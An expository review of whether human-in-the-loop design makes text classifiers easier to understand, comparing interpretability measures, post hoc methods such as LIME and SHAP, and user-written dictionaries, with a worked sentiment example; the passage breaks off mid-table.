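# Does putting people in the loop make text classifiers easier to understand?

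## Text classifiers, people in the loop, and measures of understanding

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. To build one, a developer gathers texts and the category, or label, that people chose for each. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then sort texts that nobody has labelled.

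The simplest kind of linear classifier treats a document as a bag of words, recording which words occur but not their order. Each word has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the words it finds and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.5 when the sum is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as the sum becomes very negative or very positive. Anyone can check a single decision by hand, but a vocabulary of several thousand words has too many weights for a person to keep in mind. Neural networks are harder to understand because they combine the words over many layers of arithmetic, so no single number inside the network represents a single word. Even their developers usually cannot say why a given review was classified as negative.

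Human-in-the-loop design is one response to this. People give input that repeatedly changes the model as developers build it or users work with it, instead of only supplying labels once. Advocates of the design expect it to make classifiers more accurate, and many also expect it to make them understandable, but each expectation needs its own evidence.

### Where people enter

People usually contribute to a text classifier by labelling a dataset once. Someone who marks a review "negative" doesn't record why, so the algorithm may learn any pattern that fits the labels, including one that no reader would accept.

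*Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) surveys twenty works in natural language processing. In most of the text classification systems it describes, developers train a classifier, ask people to annotate texts in light of its current behaviour, retrain it on the larger set, and then repeat the cycle. In active learning, a common version, the program selects the documents whose labels should be most informative, which saves annotators work. But training a neural network on well-chosen examples doesn't reduce its number of layers or make them easier to interpret. For human involvement to make a classifier more understandable, people probably have to contribute something besides more labels.

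People can contribute features, the properties of a text that the classifier uses. According to Wang and colleagues, Godbole and colleagues built a system in 2004 that let users add or remove the classifier's input words while labelling documents. In 2011, Settles extended the idea with a system in which people answered questions about individual words as well as whole documents.

People can also name concepts, such as "acting" or "value for money", which are broader than individual words. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) describes systems in which users label examples of a concept to train a small classifier to recognise it. It also describes interactive topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and let users decide whether certain words may share a group. The paper distinguishes this work from efforts to make the entire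 prediction process interpretable. Even when people understand the concepts a classifier uses, they may not be able to follow how it combines them.

Annotators can give reasons for their labels by marking the words or sentences they relied on. Researchers call these marked passages rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who brought together seven datasets with human rationales in *ERASER*, cite earlier findings that marking rationales adds little effort for some tasks.

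Users can also correct a classifier's explanation, which is often a highlight of the words said to have driven the decision. They strike out words that should not have counted or add ones that should. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) describes such editing as a way to score explanations, since the difference between the original and edited versions shows how far off the user thought the original was. The process is human-in-the-loop design in the sense used here only if a developer feeds the edits back into the model.

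With large language models, people can also change a classifier by changing its instructions, without changing the model's weights. A person describes the categories to the model in ordinary prose, looks at the mistakes, and rewrites the description.

These forms of input change different parts of the classifier. Word lists and concepts can replace the parts it uses to compute its output, and a classifier is interpretable by design if people can read those parts. Rationales and corrections more often adjust the existing weights without changing the architecture. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of input to have the same effect on how well people understand the classifier.

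### The claim in the surveys

Better performance was the most common goal among the works that Wang and colleagues reviewed. They add that human-in-the-loop design "can also improve the interpretability and usability of NLP models", and they support the interpretability claim with two examples. One is a system in which users write dictionaries (lists of words with a shared meaning) for a text classifier. The other is a study in which people wrote questions designed to defeat a question-answering program. Later in the survey, they state more firmly that researchers "have found" that the method enhances interpretability, citing only the question-writing study.

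The dictionary example is weaker than it looks because *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016) includes among its open questions whether features built this way are more interpretable.

The other example, *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), uses Quizbowl, an academic quiz game in which the clues run from hard to easy and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Trivia enthusiasts tried to write questions that people could answer but a program could not. As they typed, an interface showed the program's top five guesses and highlighted the words that mattered most to its current guess. One of the two programs they tried to fool was a neural network that treated each possible answer as a category, so the study is closer to text classification than the label "question answering" suggests. In the paper's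 walk-through, a writer preparing a question on Brahms sees the program answer correctly as soon as she mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl. She replaces the name with a description of his job, and the program guesses Chopin.

The method worked as an attack. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, and in the first round the accuracy of a neural model they had not targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on full questions. Human players, however, were 89.7% accurate on a sample of sixty new questions and 84.2% accurate on sixty standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

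The researchers came to understand the model better in one sense. They sorted a random sample of 100 questions by the source of difficulty and found paraphrase in 38% and multi-step reasoning in 25%. Wang and colleagues fairly describe such questions as possible probes of model behaviour. The evidence about the writers' understanding comes from edit logs and interviews. Some logs show a writer changing a highlighted word and immediately making the program answer wrongly. Another shows a writer following the highlights at every step, failing each time, and giving up. Several of the writers whom Wallace and colleagues interviewed valued the interface most for exposing clues that had appeared in many earlier questions. The researchers report no test of whether writers became better at predicting the program's answer to a new question. The main experiments used the writers' questions as a test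 set and not to change the model, so by the definition above this is a borderline case of human-in-the-loop design.

In *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim more strongly, writing that some studies "have demonstrated" it. They cite the Quizbowl study again, a sentiment analysis system, and *MARTA* by Arous, Dolamic and colleagues (2021), who trained a text classifier partly on passages that crowd workers marked as reasons. Their overview table lists interpretability as a motivation for four of nine works on language, but the figures it gives for those four are accuracy for three and precision (the share of the system's positive calls that are right) for the fourth. Both measure performance, and a classifier could improve on both without becoming easier to understand.

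None of this proves the claim false. When a survey cites a study under "interpretability", it shows that the researchers or the surveyors had interpretability in mind, but readers have to check the study itself to learn whether anyone measured it. Wang and colleagues seem to have noticed this gap, since they close by calling for rigorous user studies that measure more than model performance. They also suggest a tool that would let end users change a text classifier's feature weights and see how its behaviour changes. They expect users to gain insight from it, which is a sensible hypothesis that a user study could test.

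### What "more interpretable" may refer to

Hase and Bansal (2020) observe in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that survey papers have not settled on a definition of "interpretable". Studies that use the word have measured at least six different things.

The easiest measure of understanding to apply is the size and legibility of the model. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) presents a recent example, a classifier that decides whether one piece of text follows from another. It combines 17 named features in a logistic regression, a linear model of the kind described earlier. According to the paper, each weight directly measures how important a feature is. Checking this kind of legibility requires no participants, since one only counts the features and reads their names. But it doesn't show how well a reader understands the model. A feature may have a clear name and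 still summarise a calculation that few readers could carry out.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Researchers measure it by asking people to judge explanations, or by checking how far a highlight overlaps with the passages people marked. Mohseni and Ragan built a benchmark for the second method, in which two electrical engineers and two physicians read newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine and marked the words a reader would need to recognise the topic. These markings show which words a human reader needs, but not how the classifier would behave without them. Human markings also vary. For the film reviews in their collection, DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 between individual annotators and the majority, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement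 expected by chance.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg use a simple example to show that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose a developer adds a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations written by people. It will produce fluent, human-sounding reasons, but nothing in this setup makes them reflect the classifier's computation. They warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because an explanation can convince people even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

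Nobody can directly observe what a neural network relied on, so tests of faithfulness use indirect measures. As of 2026, these measures still give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that they rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them remains an open problem.

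A model is simulatable when a person can predict its output on new inputs, so measuring simulatability means testing people. Hase and Bansal distinguish two such tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of that text. An explanation of the text being tested may reveal the model's output, and if the classifier is usually right, participants can score well by classifying the text themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of texts and tested forward prediction on another, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. They required an answer every time and compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. Recent work sometimes replaces the participant with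 a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that these models can bypass the explanations, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the explanations would help a person.

A mental model is a person's working idea of how the classifier reaches its decisions. Researchers test it by asking which words count or in which direction a word pushes the decision. Mohseni and Ragan mention a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which participants read a classifier's if-then rules and answered questions about them. People answered faster and more accurately with independent rules than with a baseline of decision lists, where the rules come in a fixed order. Such questions test whether people understand how the classifier works. People can do well at simulation, which only requires predicting what the classifier will do, without understanding this well.

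The last measure is self-report, in which people rate how well they understand the classifier or how much they trust it. Wang and colleagues use this kind of evidence for usability, citing user studies of a topic-modelling system in which people gained trust and confidence. Ratings are easy to collect, but they record how people feel about a classifier, and people can feel that they understand something they have misunderstood.

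### A worked example

An invented classifier shows how some of these measures come apart. It is a linear sentiment model with three weights that are not zero: "Spielberg" has +1.9, "dull" has −1.5 and "lavish" has +0.1. Suppose the training data held many glowing reviews of Spielberg's films, so that the name itself became a sign of praise. The model meets this sentence:

*Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film.*

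The weights sum to 1.9 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.62, so the model predicts "positive". Most readers would probably call the sentence a mild complaint and point to "dull".

DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for testing whether a highlight is faithful. Let *x* be the text, *r* the highlighted words, *j* the class the model predicted, and *m*(·)ⱼ the probability the model gives to that class. Then

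comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed. A large drop suggests that the model used those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so a small value suggests that they were enough for the prediction. Some papers reverse the scale. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words meant to explain the prediction raised its probability.

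Removing the highlighted word "Spielberg" leaves −1.5 + 0.1 = −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20. The word alone gives 0.87. The same calculations apply to the other two words.

| Highlight | P(positive) without it | P(positive) with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42 | 0.62 − 0.87 = −0.25 |
| dull | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.62 − 0.88 = −0.26 | 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 |
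| lavish | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 | 0.62 − 0.52 = 0.10 |

"Spielberg" scores well on both measures. Removing the name flips the prediction to negative, and keeping only the name makes the model more confident than it was with the whole sentence, because "dull" no longer lowers the sum. "Dull", the reason a person would give for the positive prediction, fails on both measures. It counts against that prediction, so it cannot have caused it.

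The reader and the model disagree about the label, so they naturally have different reasons, and comparing them may be unfair. Suppose instead that the reader must defend the label "positive". She would choose "lavish", the one word of praise in the sentence. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.02, which means the model hardly used it. A highlight on "lavish" would look reasonable but would mislead anyone who took it as an account of the model's decision. Its sufficiency of 0.10 looks respectable only because this model gives an empty text a probability of 0.5, not far from the 0.62 it gives the full sentence. Highlighting nothing would score 0.12, which is one reason to read the two scores together.

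The model is also about as legible as a classifier can be. A person who has the three weights can reproduce every output, so the model is fully simulatable. If she sees only a highlight on "Spielberg", the highlight is faithful, but she can't tell from it how the model would classify a review that never mentions Spielberg. And if people rated the explanations by appeal, "lavish" might well score higher than "Spielberg", since a director's name is an odd reason to call a film good.

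### The same gaps in measured results

DeYoung and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a trained network. They took a neural classifier for film reviews and scored its words for importance in several ways. One method used attention weights, numbers inside the network that govern how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. Another was LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single text. On agreement with human rationales, measured by the area under a precision-recall curve (higher is better), attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. But on comprehensiveness, averaged over removals of between 1% and 50% of the words, LIME scored 0.187, attention 0.129 and random scores 0.058. The classifier was the same throughout, so these differences come entirely from the explanations.

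The reversal appears on five of the seven datasets in their results. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven, but attention agreed better with people on those five. On the other two, LIME led on both measures, so a plausible explanation can also be the more faithful one, though this cannot be assumed. A method that trains a classifier to attend to the words people mark could raise its agreement with people without showing whether those words drive its decisions.

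Ratings have a similar problem. Hase and Bansal ran their simulation tests with 32 trained undergraduates on film reviews and on tables of census-style data. On the reviews, participants predicted the classifier's output correctly about 63% of the time before they saw any explanations. None of five explanation methods changed that by more than four percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The groups were small and the margins of error were around ten points either way, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour, but these ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped in the counterfactual test. A researcher who had collected only the ratings could not have known whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model.

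## Post hoc explanation and how human involvement differs from it

Post hoc explanation computes a description of why a finished classifier gave a particular output, without rebuilding the classifier with people's help. For text, the description usually highlights parts of the input. This takes few resources and no annotators, so anyone who claims that human involvement makes classifiers easier to understand should compare the two approaches.

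### How LIME explains one classification

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method works on any classifier that accepts a text and returns a probability, and it needs no access to the weights inside. To explain one classification, the program does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. The number of words it keeps is also random, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty.
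2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing most of them.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of at most *K* words.
5. It reports those words and their weights in the linear model.

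Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the original text, *z* an altered copy, and *z*′ a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy keeps. LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The sum is the squared error of the simple model over all the copies. *D* measures how far a copy is from the original, and σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than *K* non-zero weights, so an explanation can use at most *K* words. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so the program selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

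The invented Spielberg classifier makes a convenient test because its true weights are known: +1.9 for "Spielberg", −1.5 for "dull" and +0.1 for "lavish". Its example sentence, "Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film", has seven words and therefore 128 possible copies, counting the full sentence and the empty one. If every copy counts equally, which leaves out the closeness weights to keep the arithmetic simple, the best linear fit is

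*g* = 0.49 + 0.39 × Spielberg − 0.29 × dull + 0.02 × lavish

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. For the full sentence this gives 0.61, close to the classifier's 0.62. With *K* = 2, the explanation would list "Spielberg" as evidence for the positive label and "dull" as evidence against it. It would omit "lavish", the word a reader might have chosen to defend the label. Restoring the closeness weights would pull the numbers towards the effect of deleting one word from the full sentence, which is 0.42 for "Spielberg" and −0.26 for "dull".

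LIME does well here, but its explanation is narrow. The fitted weights describe how the probability changes around one sentence, and they cover only the words in that sentence. If the classifier also had a large weight on "tedious", the explanation would not show it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that no small linear model will faithfully describe a classifier that is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, object to the copies because random deletion produces inputs that may never occur in real data. A copy such as "Spielberg a lavish" causes no problem for a classifier that ignores word order, but it is unlike anything in the training data of a neural network that processes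 words in sequence. The network's behaviour on such a text may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real reviews.

### Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient methods require access to the model's internals. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Neural networks represent each word by many numbers, so a developer has to combine their gradients into one score per word. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an empty text, to the actual text, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input.

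Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. To calculate a word's Shapley value for a text classifier, one adds the words of the text in every possible order, records how much the predicted probability changes when that word is added, and averages those changes. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the text, so in practice programs use a sample of them. SHAP is a widely used method based on Shapley values.

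For the Spielberg sentence, all of these scores are easy to compute by hand:

| Method | Spielberg | dull | lavish |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with all copies counted equally | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, from an empty text | 0.47 | −0.37 | 0.02 |
| Shapley values, from an empty text | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.02 |

The scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, here 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. Researchers call this property completeness.

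The methods agree on the order of the words because the classifier is simple. On a neural network, they can rank words quite differently. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, applied several of them to one classifier of film reviews. They measured comprehensiveness, which is the fall in probability when the top-ranked words are removed. It was 0.83 for sampled Shapley values, 0.60 for LIME and 0.48 for integrated gradients.

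### Four differences

With a post hoc explanation, a person usually becomes involved after training, as a reader of the explanation. In human-in-the-loop design, a person takes part repeatedly while developers are building the classifier or users are working with it.

The two also differ in whether they change the model. LIME leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so the same text gets the same output before and after an explanation. Human involvement, as defined here, has to change the model. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that falls just outside this definition. Its users shape an attribution for a language model's output themselves, and experts then choose between such human-made explanations and two automatic ones, but none of this changes the model.

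A LIME explanation is a second, smaller model, connected to the classifier's computation only by how well it fits the classifier's outputs. In a classifier that is interpretable by design, a person reads the parts that produce the output. Human involvement guarantees neither kind of connection. A user who strikes out "Spielberg" changes what the classifier learns from its data, but that doesn't make a neural network interpretable.

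Finally, the two approaches give people different work. Someone who reads highlights has to infer a general rule from single cases. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) observes that experiments on explanation tacitly leave users to explain the system to themselves. Someone in the loop has to write features, mark passages or correct mistakes, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject. She may learn about the classifier this way, but a study would have to test whether she does.

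### Legibility and human input as separate choices

A developer chooses the form of the model separately from what people contribute to it, so post hoc explanation and human involvement are not strictly alternatives. Some systems use both, some use only one, and some use neither.

| | People supply labels only | People's input repeatedly changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | A support vector machine that sorts newsgroup posts, explained with LIME | The same kind of machine, retrained after crowd workers strike out words that LIME listed |
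| Interpretable by design | A logistic regression that uses at most ten words of any review | A classifier that computes its output from word lists its users write |

Three of these classifiers come from Ribeiro and colleagues. Their support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between classes, separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They trained the ten-word logistic regression on product reviews to check LIME against a model whose basis for each prediction they already knew. Jandot and colleagues built the word-list classifier with user-written dictionaries.

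A model can be legible without a human in the loop, as the ten-word regression shows, since an algorithm chose its words. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) likewise classes rule-based systems, decision trees and sparse linear models as inherently explainable, though it notes that researchers dispute which models belong on the list. Some evidence also suggests that people benefit from a small model whoever designed it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 lay participants estimated a model's output better when it used two features instead of eight and displayed its weights. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because predicting a linear model's output only takes some multiplication.

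The crowd workers' classifier has people in the loop, but none of its parts are legible. The workers gave their input through post hoc explanations, as people do in many other human-in-the-loop systems. Retraining without the deleted words made the classifier generalise better, but it was still a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and users still needed LIME to see any of the reasons for its predictions.

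Suppose a study found that people predict the word-list classifier better than they predict the support vector machine with LIME highlights. The two differ in form as well as in human input, so either could explain the result. To attribute the difference to human input, the researchers would need a third classifier with equally short word lists compiled by an algorithm. They should also test people who didn't help build the classifier, because the builders have had extra practice with it.

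### Can people predict a classifier from its highlights?

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. They trained one support vector machine on the original newsgroup posts and another on a cleaned version without many of the words that would not generalise. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on religious web pages collected elsewhere (57.3% to 69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. But every group saw explanations of some kind, so, as Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well the workers would have done without them.

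Alqaraawi and colleagues also review other early studies, which measured trust. In one, by Lai and Tan, highlighting words made people trust a classifier of deceptive hotel reviews more, even when the highlighted words were random.

 

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to fill this gap. In the forward test, a participant studied 16 reviews, predicted the output for 16 or 32 new ones, and then repeated both steps with explanations added to the original 16. She couldn't look back at the original reviews while predicting. In the counterfactual test, she predicted the outputs for edited reviews, once without explanations and once with them. The edits left the output unchanged half the time. The classifier was a neural network that was about 81% accurate.

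The changes in participants' accuracy, in percentage points with 95% margins of error, were as follows:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census-style records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite of all four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Anchor gives a short rule consisting of a few words whose presence makes the output very likely. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. Prototype is a separate neural classifier that compares a text with stored examples, so it isn't strictly a post hoc method.

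LIME helped people with census-style records but had no measurable effect with film reviews. This may be because every record has the same few fields, so a lesson about one record carries over to the next. Film reviews share far fewer words, so the five words weighted in one review may not appear in another. Prototype explanations also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual tests when Hase and Bansal pooled both kinds of data. But they made twenty comparisons in all, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

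One of their examples shows how a highlight can fail. The classifier called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" flipped the output to negative. LIME had given all three replaced words weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a participant had no reason to expect the change. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw explanations. Yet LIME received the highest average rating of any method on text, 4.78 out of 7, for showing why the system "thought what it did".

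These results are now historical, since the classifier was a small network from before the era of large language models.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with people have not settled the question. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward test on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts themselves, then received an explanation for each text and predicted the model's output. The design has two weaknesses that Hase and Bansal had guarded against. The models were right on 80% to 90% of these texts, and the explanations could reveal the output because they showed how much each concept contributed to each class.

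In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates rated three kinds of explanation of a language model. The attribution heatmap, a form of coloured highlighting, had the lowest median score in the study for ease of use, 3 out of 5. These ratings are self-reported and measure ease of use rather than prediction, but they count against the common assumption that novices find highlights the easiest kind of explanation.

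*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes a more controlled approach, using time-series plots. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew which points in each plot determined its classification, which nobody can know for certain with a trained neural network. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without. A version of this design for text would add useful evidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defends using language models in place of human participants because earlier work found a positive correlation between the models' scores and human judgments of usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives reasons for caution. In its experiments, a language model was given LIME word scores for some texts and asked to predict a text classifier's output on others. The LIME scores improved the main model's predictions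 by a statistically significant but small amount.

This is probably because the simulator could already predict many of the classifier's outputs without explanations. Given only the task description and class names, it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so always naming the true class would have scored 0.5. A score of 0.7 means the simulator also reproduced at least 40% of the errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder. Film reviews are easier to classify directly, so they may be a poor test of explanations for people too.

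The size of the highlight may also matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model to predict how three others would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Naming the most important sentence raised the rate of exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 points, while naming the most important word changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent prose raised it by about two points. The task is question answering and no people took part, so the result only suggests what to try with text classifiers. It fits an example in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), where a negative review contains the phrase "very little positive" and highlighting "positive" alone would mislead readers.

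### The dispute over post hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Hase and Bansal summarise her position, a model is interpretable if people can directly understand its computations, while post hoc explanations are approximations that may mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues concede part of this, writing that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model. A shorter explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person who relies on it for a decision about parole or a loan can't easily tell whether hers is one of them.

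*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) traces the disagreement to different beliefs about what is possible. Supporters of interpretable models hold that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Supporters of post hoc methods think that black boxes can be explained, even if this is difficult, and will suit a wider range of tasks. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) makes a practical case for post hoc methods, arguing that interpretable models may be too limited for complex tasks and that post hoc methods work on models developers have already trained. This matters when a company cannot realistically replace a classifier it already uses.

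In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on some of the most common methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

A classifier with a single input, such as the length of a review, shows the problem. Completeness requires the score for length to equal the classifier's output for the review minus its average output over the baseline. Two such classifiers could both output 0.7 for the review and average 0.5 over the baseline, even if a slightly longer review would raise the output of one and lower the output of the other. Length would get a score of 0.2 in both, so a user couldn't tell from the score which way the output would move.

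The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be her lowest probability of answering correctly across all the models in which it rises, and sensitivity her lowest across all those in which it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would achieve 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

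This is a worst-case result about what attributions can guarantee. It applies to model classes rich enough to include such pairs, such as moderately complex neural networks. Most attribution methods handle linear models correctly. The result also assumes features that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover what happens when someone deletes a word. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on networks trained on real tables and images, though LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables. How far the result carries over to highlights on text remains open.

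Defenders of post hoc explanation can reply that faithfulness can be tested. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on the ten-word logistic regression and a similarly restricted decision tree, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models had used. LIME also exposed a fault in their newsgroup classifier. LIME's explanations listed words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

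In Brinner and Zarrieß's results, post hoc methods also do better than one family of supposedly more transparent models, networks that select some of the words and are trained to classify from the selection. On film reviews, these networks scored between 0.21 and 0.35 for comprehensiveness, against 0.60 for LIME on a standard classifier. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a long review may contain several passages that each support the same label, and removing one leaves the others. Brinner and Zarrieß also note that Shapley values do well partly because they closely match what the test measures. Their own model, which learns to mark its reasons while still classifying from the full text, scored 0.85, slightly above the Shapley values.

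*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post hoc methods can succeed but argues that standard training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards correct predictions, not explainable ones. The risk of a misleading explanation is greater if a developer has something to hide. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* cites work showing that adversaries can build models for which LIME and SHAP produce whatever explanation the adversary wants. In that case, a good score on an ordinary faithfulness test would give little reason to trust the explanation.

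Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when each explanation has to be right, as when someone is entitled to the reasons for a decision about her. It is weaker when a developer is looking for faults, because she can check a suspicion before acting on it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend checking directly, by stating the question precisely and querying the model many times. A developer who suspected the Spielberg classifier could replace the name with other directors' names in a few hundred reviews and count how often the output changed. She would first need a reason to suspect the name, and a LIME highlight is an easy way to get one.

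## Word lists and rules written by people

A developer who doesn't want a director's name to count as praise can choose the classifier's words herself. She might write one list of words for praise and another for boredom, then let the algorithm learn a single weight for each list. Jandot and colleagues call such lists dictionaries. Their 2016 paper describes how to write them while labelling documents and compares the resulting classifiers with one that uses a bag of words.

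### Teaching a classifier with dictionaries

The person who builds the classifier, whom the paper calls the teacher, works in a loop:

1. She picks a document that is likely to confuse the current classifier, labels it and adds it to the training set.
2. The program retrains the classifier.
3. If the classifier still disagrees with one of her labels, she looks for a missing feature that would let it tell the two kinds of document apart.
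4. She adds a dictionary or edits an existing one, and the program retrains again.

She stops when the classifier's answers are close enough to her own.

Suppose a classifier that finds web pages about music misses a page about pianos. Adding the word "piano" would fix this error, but Jandot and colleagues advise adding a dictionary of musical instruments, which should also prevent errors on pages the person teaching the classifier hasn't seen. The program can suggest words for the dictionary. Given "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", it suggested words including "bassoon", "cello" and "ibanez", a guitar brand.

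If *N* positions in a document match a dictionary, the value of that feature is

*F* = log(1 + *N*)

With natural logarithms, one match gives 0.69 and ten matches give 2.40, so each additional match adds less. A logistic regression then learns one weight per dictionary.

The formula does not depend on which words matched, so a classifier trained on pages about guitars can also classify pages about cellos. But one ambiguous word can make a list unreliable. A list of months has to include "May", so it also matches "May I help you".

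### Smoothed dictionaries

To deal with this problem, Jandot and colleagues use the surrounding words to determine what counts as a match. For each dictionary, they train a second model on a large body of unlabelled text. The model divides the text on each side of the target into five windows, which contain the nearest word, then the next two, four, eight and sixteen words. For each of the ten windows, it estimates the odds that the target belongs to the dictionary, given the words in that window. A logistic regression combines the ten estimates into one probability, and the position counts as a match if the probability reaches a threshold. The feature value is again log(1 + *N*), where *N* is now the number of these smoothed matches.

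The paper ranks occurrences of "may" by their probability of belonging to the dictionary of months:

| Context | Probability |
|---|---|
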